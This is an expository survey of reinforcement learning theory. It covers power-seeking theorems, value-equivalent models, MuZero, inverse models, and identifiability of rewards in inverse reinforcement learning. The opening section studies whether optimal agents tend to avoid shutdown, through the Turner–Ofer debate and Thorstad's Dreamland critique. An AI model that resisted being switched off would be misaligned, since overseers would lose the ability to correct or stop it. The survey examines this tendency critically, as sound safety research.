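| Position, with five "off" states to choose from | 5/6 | 2/3 | 5/7 |

Ofer's conclusion is exact for an infinite tree, because the possible futures from any two states are copies of each other. In a finite tree it holds for states at the same depth, which is enough to compare left with right. But it requires the log to keep recording after the agent is off. Ofer accepts that the argument does not apply to environments in which the agent can lose its influence, and gives the example of a sales chatbot whose state consists of all the text so far. The modeller has to decide whether that state includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed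 the window.

#### Turner's reply

Turner says he used to accept the objection. He now answers that a real agent receives its observations in one particular encoding and issues its actions in another. Given these encodings and the way the world responds, the transition probabilities are facts, not modelling choices. To say that the "game over" screen in Pac-Man is secretly "5 googolplex" different states would be to make a false claim about the encoding. He agrees that if the claim were true, optimal policies would tend to die at once.

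This rules out imaginary states, but not a log that is actually part of the agent's observations. With such a log, Turner concedes, all states have equal POWER under independent rewards, and most reward functions on the enlarged set of states do not favour staying on. He objects that the log would be strange, because it would have to record the choices of an agent that has been blown up.

Ofer replies that security-camera footage would serve the same purpose as a log, and so would any deterministic, time-reversible world, because its present state reveals its entire past. But Turner points out that an agent that is off can no longer affect the footage. The time-reversible world has a similar gap, because Ofer makes an exception for cases where several actions have the same effect, and after a shutdown no action has any effect. The tree therefore needs an agent that is still running and leaving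 traces somewhere, like the robot Ofer imagines locked in a box while a logger detects its choices.

Whether the box is a loss for this robot depends on what its reward can distinguish. If every log entry has its own random reward, the box offers as many prospects as the world outside, as in the third row of the table. If the reward ignores the log, being in the box is no better than being off, and the share of assignments that favour left falls from 1/2 back to 1/3. Turner makes the general point that a distribution over rewards that ignore the log produces the same tendencies with or without the log. So the encodings determine the states, but the prediction also depends on a distribution over rewards, which they do not supply. Both men suggest giving more weight to simple reward functions, but neither works out which actions those would favour.

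#### Who chooses the encoding?

Another commenter, whom Turner calls Adam, agrees with Turner's conclusion but not his reasoning. The encoding determines the MDP, but somebody has to choose the encoding. If Pac-Man had only three states, for the start, the ghost and living happily ever after, avoiding the ghost would no longer count as seeking power. This corresponds to merging the rooms in the table. Adam expects the need for good performance to rule out encodings this coarse, and the wish for simplicity to rule out Ofer's log.

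Turner answers that the encoding is an empirical fact about whichever agent people build, and that it need not be unique. To predict what agents will do, he recommends applying the theory to each encoding they might have. This answer is enough for an existing agent with a known interface, but for agents that nobody has built yet, uncertainty about the encoding makes the prediction uncertain too. Turner finds it plausible that the encoding makes little difference in practice, but says he is not yet claiming this.

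Jiang's screen example suggests that even an existing program can leave open which MDP its agent faces. The network receives a small image if a separate routine shrinks each screen, but the full image if its own first layer does the shrinking. The program behaves identically either way, so taking the network's input as the state gives two MDPs for the same behaviour. POWER is an average of optimal values, so like them it depends on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. It can differ between the two MDPs if the agent can steer between final screens that only the full image distinguishes.

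Turner's argument also assumes that the next observation depends only on the current observation and action. He thinks the same point holds for POMDPs, but in a POMDP the observations need not determine the hidden states, as the chains $M$ and $M'$ showed. Taking the whole history of actions and observations as the state always restores the Markov property, but no history occurs twice, so the result is a tree much like Ofer's.

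#### Dreamland

Adding states can also be a proposal to change the environment rather than redescribe it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward assignments favour entering it.

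Thorstad sees two possible responses. One is to accept that most agents would go to Dreamland and count sheep, in which case the danger is easy to avoid. The other is to argue that a capable agent would notice how similar Dreamland's states are and value them similarly. But then a single shutdown state is not much different from Dreamland, and the number of states is weak evidence of whether an agent would resist being switched off.

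Turner's reply about encodings does not help here, because Dreamland's states would be real. His reasoning about the five googolplex screens implies that optimal policies would tend to enter Dreamland. The second response seems more realistic for agents trained on rewards that people designed, since few designers would reward one way of counting sheep more than another. The theorems would still hold, but what is true for most arrangements of rewards would be weaker evidence about most agents. Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that people may be more likely to specify some arrangements than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They add that avoiding harmful incentives may still be hard.

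Turner has not withdrawn his claim about encodings, and the post is still on his website with the same conclusion, under the title *MDPs are not subjective*. But he has changed his mind about the value of studying optimal policies. Elsewhere on the site, he calls that approach a misleading way to think about AI alignment and prefers a later paper of his that has a better chance of applying to realistic agents and the way they are trained.

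## Transition models that differ but serve equally well, 2020 to 2026

Many reinforcement learning agents plan with a model. They estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from experience, then work out which actions are best if the estimates are right. An agent with limited memory may be unable to represent the true probabilities, but it can still plan well if its errors don't affect the values it needs. Fewer errors are harmless as the agent's tasks become more varied. If an agent can pursue enough different goals, the true transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

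### Value equivalence

Planning programs use a model mainly to compute Bellman updates. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that gives each state a number, the update is the right side of the Bellman equation with $v$ in place of $V^\pi$.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent for a set $\Pi$ of policies and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions if they give the same update for every policy in $\Pi$ and every function in $\mathcal{V}$.

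Suppose an action leads to three states with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and we already know the rewards. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only the function with values 0, 1 and 2, a model only needs to match that function's average, which is 1.1. The probabilities 0.45, 0 and 0.55 give the same average, so they are just as good. If we add the function with values 1, 0 and 0, the first probability has to be 0.2, and then only the true probabilities fit. Adding the function with values 0, 2 and 4 instead would not rule out any more models, because it is a multiple of the first.

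Enlarging either set can only shrink the class of equivalent models. A new function helps only if it isn't a weighted sum of the functions already in $\mathcal{V}$. One policy per action is enough, because the update for any other policy is a weighted average of the updates for single actions. With known rewards, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave a class of transition models with dimension at most

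$$|S|\,\bigl(|S||A| - mk\bigr).$$

With 104 states and four actions, a transition model has 42,848 free parameters. With four policies, 52 functions reduce the bound to 21,632, and 104 functions reduce it to zero, which leaves only the true model, or no model if the program cannot represent the true one.

If an agent approximates values by a weighted sum of features, Grimm and colleagues recommend using those features as the set of functions $\mathcal{V}$. The model then has to predict only the average of each feature in the next state. If the features are groups of states, it has to predict only the probability of moving from each state to each group. This still assumes that the agent knows its current state. A learner in the red-and-blue processes does not know its state, so it cannot check the updates state by state.

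Value equivalence matters most when a program's model is too simple to be accurate. Suppose a model can predict only one next state for each action, but an action leads to a state worth 0 with probability 0.6 and to a state worth 10 with probability 0.4. Predicting the more likely state gives a value of 0, while predicting a third state worth 4 gives the correct average, even if the action never leads to that state.

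Grimm and colleagues compared two ways of training a transition model, using a maze with four rooms, a game of catching a falling object and a pole-balancing task. They collected transitions with random actions, then trained one model to make the observed transitions as likely as possible and another, the value-equivalent model, to match Bellman updates. They limited both models to the same complexity, planned with each and ran the resulting policies in the real environment. Over 30 runs per setting, value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when the complexity limit was tight.

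### Equal values, different dynamics

Only the true model is value equivalent for all functions, and planning requires less than that. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that each policy in $\Pi$ have the same value function in the model as in the environment. For each policy, it is enough to check that the model and the environment give the same Bellman update when applied to that policy's own value function.

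They illustrate the difference with a ring and a false ring. In the ring, there is only one action, and each state leads to the next until the last leads back to the first. In the false ring, every state leads only to itself and pays $(1-\gamma)$ times its value in the ring. Here is a ring of three states with $\gamma = 0.9$:

| State | Reward in ring | Next state in ring | Value in both | Reward in false ring | Next state in false ring |
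|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.69 | 0.369 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 2.99 | 0.299 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3.32 | 0.332 | 3 |

The two are interchangeable only for computing values. Anyone who sees a single reward can tell them apart, so they don't meet the definition of indistinguishable used for observers. The dynamics can differ even when the rewards are the same. For example, if state 2 of the ring led to state 1 with probability 9/19 and otherwise back to itself, the average value of the next state would still be 3.32, so no value would change.

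A model that gives every deterministic policy its true value is enough for optimal planning, because it ranks these policies correctly and at least one of them is optimal. Leaving out even one policy can break this guarantee, because that policy may be the only optimal one. The model can give any dynamics to a part of the state that never affects the value of any policy, such as the background of an image. Grimm and colleagues trained a model of the four-room maze that gave nearly correct values, even though its simulated agent often moved diagonally, which the real maze does not allow.

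A model of this kind depends on the reward it was built for. If a new task rewards reaching state 3, an agent that starts in state 1 and plans with the false ring will conclude that it can never reach it.

#### The link to MuZero

MuZero is a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Its training compares the model's predicted rewards, values and action probabilities with targets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the transition probabilities have no target of their own, so training does not directly push them towards the true ones.

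Grimm and colleagues prove that a simplified version of MuZero's loss, multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on the squared error in proper value equivalence for MuZero's current policy, so reducing the loss limits that error. They assume that the largest error in the estimated values is at most a fixed multiple of the typical error. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) relates the same class of models to $Q^\pi$-irrelevance, one of the five kinds of state abstraction.

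The result covers one policy, but planning is guaranteed to be optimal only if the result holds for every deterministic policy. Grimm and colleagues therefore stored 128 earlier policies with their value functions and trained the model to predict those values too. They compared this version with ordinary MuZero on 57 Atari games, using 500 million frames per game and three runs each. The average score rose from 38,698 to 52,821 in Alien and from 504 to 770 in Breakout, but fell from 6,631 to 4,239 in Amidar. Across all the games, the improvement was small but statistically significant ($p = 0.044$).

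### Predicting the action from two states

An inverse model works in the other direction. Given two successive states, it predicts which action the agent took between them. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(a \mid s,s') = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)}{J(s,s')}, \qquad J(s,s') = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,b),$$

where $J(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the policy. Hutter and Hansen (2022), in *Uniqueness and Complexity of Inverse MDP Models*, ask when the inverse model and the policy together determine the transition probabilities.

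Only $J$ is missing. Multiplying the first equation by $J(s,s')$ and adding up over the next states gives

$$\sum_{s'} p(a \mid s,s')\,J(s,s') = \pi(a \mid s).$$

For each state $s$, this gives one equation per action, with one unknown per next state. Hutter and Hansen prove that the transition probabilities are unique exactly when, for every $s$, the matrix of $p(a \mid s,s')$ has rank equal to the number of states. This requires at least as many actions as states, which few environments of interest have.

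The condition can fail even with two states and two actions. Suppose the agent picks "left" or "right" with equal probability. From state 1, "left" leads to state 1 and "right" to state 2, each with probability 0.75, and otherwise the agent ends up in the other state. From state 2, either action takes the agent to state 1 with probability 0.5 in one environment and 0.75 in another. For transitions from state 2, the inverse model gives each action a probability of 0.5 in both environments, whatever state comes next, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

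Looking two steps ahead distinguishes the two environments. If the agent starts in state 1 and is there again two steps later, the probability that its first action was "right" is 0.50 in the first environment and 0.55 in the second. With $d$ states and $k \le d$ actions, one-step inverse models typically leave $d(d-k)$ parameters undetermined, or 456 for a grid with 24 cells and five actions. Hutter and Hansen recovered the transition probabilities in grids of this size by adding the two-step inverse model. But they also constructed environments in which inverse models for any fixed number of steps are not enough. They suspect that deciding whether the transition probabilities are uniquely determined may be NP-hard, but have no proof.

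Inverse models lose information about the parts of the world that the agent cannot influence. If clouds move independently of a robot, and the robot's policy ignores them, the inverse model is the same however the clouds move. This loss makes it harder to recover the full dynamics, but it can help in choosing features.

### Features that keep the Markov property

*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) uses inverse models to find a feature map $\phi$ whose features form a Markov process. The method doesn't need rewards or a model that predicts the next image. It assumes that each observation reveals the underlying state, as a clear camera image of a maze does.

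An inverse model is not enough on its own. In the paper's example, an agent can enter a merged pair of states from the left or the right, and one action takes it back to the side it came from. The action can be inferred from each move using either the full state or the features alone, so the inverse model works equally well with either. But if actions are random, the features alone give a probability of 0.5 that this action returns the agent to the left, while an observer who remembers that the agent just came from the left knows that it will. Since the agent can stay in the pair for any number of steps, no fixed amount of memory is always enough.

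Write $z = \phi(x)$ and $z' = \phi(x')$ for the features of a state $x$ and the next state $x'$. Allen and colleagues require two conditions at every step, for every policy that treats states with equal features alike:

1. The inverse model is the same whether it uses the features or the full states.
2. The current features change the probabilities of the next features and of the next full state by the same factor:

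$$\frac{P(z' \mid z)}{P(z')} = \frac{P(x' \mid z)}{P(x')}.$$

The second condition means that, once the next features are known, the current features give no further information about the next full state. The first ensures that the action gives none either. Together they guarantee that the whole visible history gives no more information about the underlying state than the current features do. The features, actions and rewards then form a Markov decision process, although its transition probabilities may depend on the policy and change over time. Bisimulation requires more, because it covers every policy, including those that treat merged states differently.

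Features can meet both conditions and still omit information the agent needs to act well. For example, a light might turn red or green at random at each step, whatever the agent does, with the agent earning 1 for pressing the button of the same colour. A feature map that ignores the light meets both conditions, because the past never helps predict the next colour. An agent with those features earns 0.5 per step on average instead of 1. Allen and colleagues say that the Markov property is only one of several properties a good representation needs. Their method can also use rewards when they are available.

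In practice, they train an encoder together with an inverse model, which predicts the action from successive feature vectors, and a second network that distinguishes real successive pairs from shuffled ones. On a 6 × 6 grid seen through noisy images, they trained the encoder on random moves without rewards and then froze it. An agent using its features learned to navigate as well as one given its true coordinates. Training with the inverse model alone did about as well, so this experiment doesn't show that the second condition was needed. On a set of simulated control tasks, adding their training objective to a strong image-based method sped up learning on four tasks and slowed it on one.

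### Recovering the dynamics from an agent's choices

Planning works out a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from the policy and the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) solves the remaining problem of recovering the environment's transition probabilities from an agent's policy for many known goals.

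They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher in the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent must succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable probability.

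#### A bet on the number of successes

To estimate $p = P(s' \mid s,a)$, one offers the agent a choice between two bets. In both, the agent takes action $a$ $N$ times, going to state $s$ each time to do so. It wins the first bet if the next state is $s'$ at most $r$ times, and the second if it is $s'$ more than $r$ times. The goal also requires a different first action for each bet, so the agent's first action shows which bet it chose.

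An optimal agent picks the likelier bet. With $p = 0.3$ and $N = 20$, the chance of at most five successes is 0.42, and the chance of at most six is 0.61. As $r$ rises from 0, the agent therefore switches from the second bet to the first at $r = 6$, which suggests that $p$ is near $6/20$. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. If $\delta = 0.3$, the only $r$ at which it can choose either bet is 5, where the worse bet is still 71% as likely to succeed as the better one.

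Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each trial takes two subgoals and the first action takes one, so $n = 2N+1$. For a perfect agent, the bound is then $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, which is the standard error of the success rate observed in $N$ real trials. Here the first action is enough, so nobody has to run the trials. With $p = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the bound is 0.068. For any $\delta$ below 1, it shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so even an agent that often fails must encode accurate probabilities if it can pursue long enough goals. At any fixed depth, however, the bound is large relative to $p$ when transitions are rare. With $p = 0.001$ and the same $n$ and $\delta$, it is nearly five times $p$.

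#### How strong are the assumptions?

This is compatible with proper value equivalence, where an agent can plan optimally with the wrong dynamics, because the range of tasks differs. A model that is right for one reward can fail for another, and each additional goal rules out some wrong models, as each additional function does in value equivalence. Richens and colleagues also prove that an optimal policy for all goals that concern only the next state gives no useful bound on any transition probability. Batra's counterexample for rewards on states and actions shows that looking further ahead is not always enough. The bets reveal more because they can depend on how often a particular transition happens.

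Few agents would meet the success condition for every goal. The proof uses only a small set of goals, but they are unusual. For example, a choice of bets on 20 trials, written out in full, lists every possible order of successes and failures, about a million sequences. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

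The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the dynamics, though Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the agent plans with this information. They add that even exact transition probabilities usually leave some causal questions open. For instance, if a lamp and a buzzer change in the same step, the probabilities may not show whether one causes the other.

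#### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below 1/2. Some such limit is unavoidable. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between the two bets and then plays the chosen one as well as possible, its probability of winning is always 1/2. It meets the success condition with $\delta = 1/2$ on these goals, but its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The error bound is also weaker, at 0.113 instead of 0.068 for $p = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and depth 101.

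Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, so million-item lists are unnecessary, and that the error then falls as $\log n / n$. A further extension covers agents that see only part of the state, but not in every case, because if all states give the same observation, the agent's behaviour cannot reveal how it moves between them.

#### Using the agent's values

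Most reinforcement learning agents are not trained on sequences of subgoals. But many learn action values, which contain more information than their choices. In a draft of *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), Letcher, Richardson and Foerster ask when these values determine the dynamics, if we know the policy, the discount factor and the reward for each goal $g$. With a reward $r_g(s')$ for arriving in a state, the Bellman equation is

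$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\bigr].$$

Everything except $P$ is known, so each goal gives one linear equation for the unknown probabilities. One goal usually leaves many solutions, which are value equivalent. With as many sufficiently varied goals as states, there is almost always exactly one solution, even if the policy is far from optimal. The exceptions include an environment where the method fails only at $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{2}$.

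If every action is deterministic, a single goal is usually enough to identify the next state. The action's value then equals the bracketed term for that state, so we only have to find the state whose term matches. This fails when two states have the same term, which can easily happen if most rewards are zero. Adding a little random noise to each state's reward almost surely breaks such ties.

Letcher and colleagues propose the method for giving an existing agent new goals or safety constraints without extensive retraining. They do not recommend it to anyone who only wants a model and can still interact with the environment, since learning one directly is more efficient.

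## What demonstrations reveal about a reward, 2021 to 2026

The ratios of an entropy-regularised agent's action probabilities show how close the other actions come to the best one in value, which we can't learn from an agent that always takes the best action. These probabilities narrow the possible rewards to a family that we can write down exactly, though they don't determine which one is the agent's.

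### One reward for every value function

Let the agent maximise the discounted sum of its rewards $f(s,a)$ plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its action probabilities. The larger $\lambda$ is, the more randomly it acts. Its optimal policy is the softmax rule again, now with values divided by $\lambda$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda}, \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\lambda},$$

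where $Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] + V(s).$$

If an observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, the only unknown on the right is $V$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that $V$ could be any function. If the policy gives every action a positive probability, then for each function $v$ exactly one reward produces that policy and has $v$ as its value function.

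The proof is short. Choose any $v$ and define $f$ by the formula, with $v$ in place of $V$. Then $f(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a] = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$, and so

$$\lambda \log \sum_a e^{(\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s))/\lambda} = v(s) + \lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = v(s),$$

because the probabilities sum to 1. This means that $v$ satisfies the agent's own Bellman equation. Because of discounting, that equation has only one solution, so $v$ is the value function for $f$, and the optimal policy is $\pi$.

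Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The policy gives $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so $n$ unknowns remain, one per state. Replacing one $v$ with another is potential shaping, the same ambiguity that Magnac and Thesmar found in the economists' models.

Take an environment with two states and two actions, where "stay" keeps the agent in its state and "move" takes it to the other one. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, and suppose the agent chooses each action half the time in both states. Here are the rewards for two choices of $v$:

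| Values of states 1 and 2 | Stay in 1 | Move from 1 | Stay in 2 | Move from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 1 and 0 | −0.593 | 0.307 | −0.693 | −1.593 |

Under the first reward, the agent is indifferent to everything. Under the second, state 1 is worth 1 more than state 2, but the reward for leaving state 1 is 0.9 higher than for staying. This difference exactly offsets the discounted value lost by leaving, so the agent again chooses each action half the time.

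Suppose the environment changes so that both actions in state 1 lead to state 2. Neither action now leads to a better next state, so only the bonus remains. Under the first reward, the agent still chooses "move" 50% of the time in state 1. Under the second, it chooses "move" with probability $e^{0.307}/(e^{0.307} + e^{-0.593})$, or 71%.

Cao and colleagues found the same thing in a randomly generated environment with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave a search algorithm the exact policy and transition probabilities and started it from six random points. The rewards it found reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. Since there was no sampling error, more data could not have helped.

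The theorem assumes that $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are known. Doubling $\lambda$ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged, so demonstrations can only determine rewards in units of $\lambda$. Identifying the discount factor also requires evidence beyond the demonstrations. For example, an indifferent agent would follow the 50–50 policy above with any discount factor.

### What one agent's behaviour is enough for

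Setting $v = 0$ gives the reward $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which an observer can calculate from the policy alone. Cao and colleagues point out that some maximum-entropy methods make this choice implicitly, which amounts to assuming that the agent cares only about its next reward. The assumption is often false, but the resulting reward is still useful.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that it correctly gives the difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. The effect of potential shaping cancels in the comparison. In the two-state example, starting from state 1, the policies of always staying and always moving both have a value of −6.93 under the first reward and −5.93 under the second.

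The same reasoning applies to some changes in the agent's choices. If a hospital removes one of a doctor's treatment options, the remaining treatments still have the same effects, so every reward in the family predicts the same new behaviour. The observer can also calculate how much the doctor gains or loses from the change. Neither result holds when the transition probabilities change, as the two predictions of 50% and 71% show.

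Finding the reward itself requires more than demonstrations. Van der Laan and colleagues fix the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy, and prove that exactly one reward in the family then fits. The economists' anchor action is the special case where the reference policy always takes the same action. Another convention makes the rewards in each state average zero over all actions.

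The averages can also come from measurement. Suppose somebody runs a small trial in the two-state environment, choosing actions by tossing a fair coin, and records an average reward of −0.143 in state 1 and −1.143 in state 2. Together with the policy, these averages determine all four rewards in the second row of the table. Setting the averages to zero instead makes every reward zero, and the prediction for the changed environment goes back to 50%. A convention like this makes the answer unique, but finding the correct answer requires a measurement or some other knowledge of the reward.

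Most of the paper by van der Laan and colleagues is about estimation. They show how to compute valid confidence intervals for such quantities when flexible machine-learning methods estimate the policy and the transitions.

### A second environment or discount factor

An agent's choices depend on both the immediate reward and the value of the next state. Observing an agent with the same reward in another environment can separate the two. In the changed two-state environment, both actions in state 1 lead to the same state, so the agent's choice there depends only on the immediate rewards. An observer who sees it choose "move" 71% of the time can rule out the first reward.

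In general, suppose that $f$ explains the behaviour in both environments. Another reward, $f + \Delta$, does so too only if $\Delta$ has the form of a change in values in each of them:

$$\Delta(s,a) = w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s') \mid s,a] = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde w(s') \mid s,a].$$

The tildes mark the second environment. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if these equations force $w$ or $\tilde w$ to be constant. $\Delta$ is then also constant, so the reward is identifiable up to an additive constant. There is one equation for each state and action but only two unknowns for each state, so the condition usually holds if the actions have sufficiently varied effects. In the example, the two actions in state 1 have the same effect in the changed environment. The equations for state 1 therefore give $0.1\,w(1) = w(1) - 0.9\,w(2)$,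 so $w(1) = w(2)$.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this definition into a test a computer can run. Let $T_a$ and $\tilde T_a$ be the transition matrices for action $a$. For each action, write the matrices $I - \gamma T_a$ and $I - \tilde\gamma \tilde T_a$ side by side, and stack the results for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank $2|S| - 1$. The rank can never reach $2|S|$, because no behaviour reveals the constant. For the two-state pair the rank is 3, as required.

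Changing only the discount factor can be enough. If two agents act in the same environment, the test is whether the differences $T_a - T_b$ between one fixed action $a$ and each other action $b$ have rank $|S| - 1$ when stacked together. The two-state environment passes. An agent with a discount factor of 0, for example, would respond only to its immediate rewards, and under the second reward it would move from state 1 with probability 71%. When Cao and colleagues added a policy for a discount factor of 0.25 to the one they had for 0.95, their search recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. Rolland and colleagues ran their test on 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states, and every pair had the required rank of 35.

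#### Variables that no action affects

Some rewards stay ambiguous no matter how many agents one observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, which changes over time in a way that depends only on its own past. If the reward gains a bonus on every sunny day, no agent changes its behaviour, because no action affects how many sunny days there will be and every policy therefore gains the same amount on average.

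For the same reason, this ambiguity does no harm as long as actions cannot affect the variable. A reward with a spurious bonus for sunshine still predicts well what an agent will do in a rainier place. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask when a reward that fits the observed agents is certain to give an optimal policy in a new environment. This is certain exactly when watching an agent there would rule out no further rewards, which is again a condition on ranks.

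They tried this on a grid with 400 states in which a random wind pushes the agent. After they observed four agents under different wind distributions, observing more agents added nothing. The reward they recovered was not the true one, but an agent trained on it behaved optimally under wind distributions that none of the four had faced. They conjecture that the number of agents needed depends on how many directions the wind can blow.

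#### When the transitions are only estimates

The rank test is unreliable when the transition matrices are estimated from data. An exogenous variable lowers the rank because some combinations of columns cancel exactly. Small random errors in the estimates break this cancellation and raise the rank, so the reward appears identifiable when it isn't.

Rolland and colleagues give a safer version of the test that allows for estimation error. If each estimated matrix is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix must exceed $\varepsilon\sqrt{2|A|}$ times the larger discount factor. With five actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the threshold is 0.028. A pair of environments that passes only narrowly may still be of little use, because small errors in the estimated policies then produce large errors in the reward.

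### One agent with a deadline

An agent that knows when its task will end behaves a little like a series of agents with different discount factors. On its last step, it considers only immediate rewards. On the step before, it looks one step ahead, and so on.

Suppose the agent in the two-state environment has a deadline, with no extra reward at the end. Under the first reward, it chooses each action half the time throughout. Under the second, it does the same until the last step, when it moves from state 1 with probability 71% and from state 2 with probability 29%. An observer who sees enough last steps can therefore tell the two rewards apart without a second environment.

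Kuno Kim and colleagues studied this case in 2021 for deterministic environments and rewards that stay the same over time. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random outcomes and any known final reward. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state within $d$ steps, demonstrations with a deadline of $d+1$ steps or more determine the reward up to a constant. For the two-state environment, a deadline of two steps is enough.

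The option of staying put matters because it lets a policy change how long it spends in each state. A token on a chessboard that must move to a neighbouring square every turn alternates between white and black. With $\gamma = 0.9$, we can add 9 to every reward on a white square and subtract 10 from every reward on a black one. Each white square followed by a black one then contributes $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$. No policy can alter the alternation, so the change affects all policies equally and no behaviour reveals it. If the token may also stay where it is, the policy determines how long it spends on each colour, and the ambiguity disappears.

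Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, found the same effect in a grid of 25 cells with a deadline of 15 steps. The reward was identifiable up to a constant from any starting cell, but not after they removed the moves that leave the agent where it is. They also made the check practical by solving for all the invisible changes to the reward at once, in polynomial time. Checking the general condition of Cao and colleagues requires comparing all possible sequences of actions, whose number grows exponentially with the deadline.

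#### Rewards that change over time

The deadline helps identify the reward only if the reward is the same at every step. If it can differ from step to step, each step has its own free value for each state, and behavior at the last step no longer gives information about the reward at earlier steps.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, deal with this by assuming that rewards change rarely. Of all the explanations that fit, they choose one with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each reward over as many steps as it can explain before starting a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. Settling the later intervals first is safe because potential shaping can absorb any difference in the values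 at the end of an earlier interval, so those values don't affect whether one reward can explain it.

They tested the algorithm on a small grid where the reward changed five times in 50 steps. Given the exact policy, it found all five changes. It needed far more demonstrations to do so when it had to estimate the policy:

| Demonstrations | Average number of changes found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
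| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

With too little data the method errs towards a reward that is too stable, and it never reported more changes than there were.

A second version allows the reward to change at every step, but assumes that it is always a mixture of a few features, which need not be known. A matrix of the rewards with one column per step then has low rank. Minimising the rank is hard, so the method minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values instead. The recovered reward also predicted behaviour well in two altered grids, one with walls and one with cells that are hard to leave. Its log-likelihoods were −1.252 and −1.244, compared with −1.250 and −1.222 for the true reward. Two earlier methods scored between −1.278 and −1.355.

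### How many demonstrations?

Once there are enough assumptions to identify the reward, the remaining problem is statistical. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study an agent with a deadline whose reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the typical error. Unlike earlier guarantees for the weights, theirs does not require the demonstrations to cover every state.

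If each action has only one possible outcome and the features can express the true reward, no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors. It is not known whether this also holds when outcomes are random. Maximum likelihood might need fewer demonstrations in that case, but it leads to an optimisation problem that may have no efficient solution. The method that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse avoids this difficulty.

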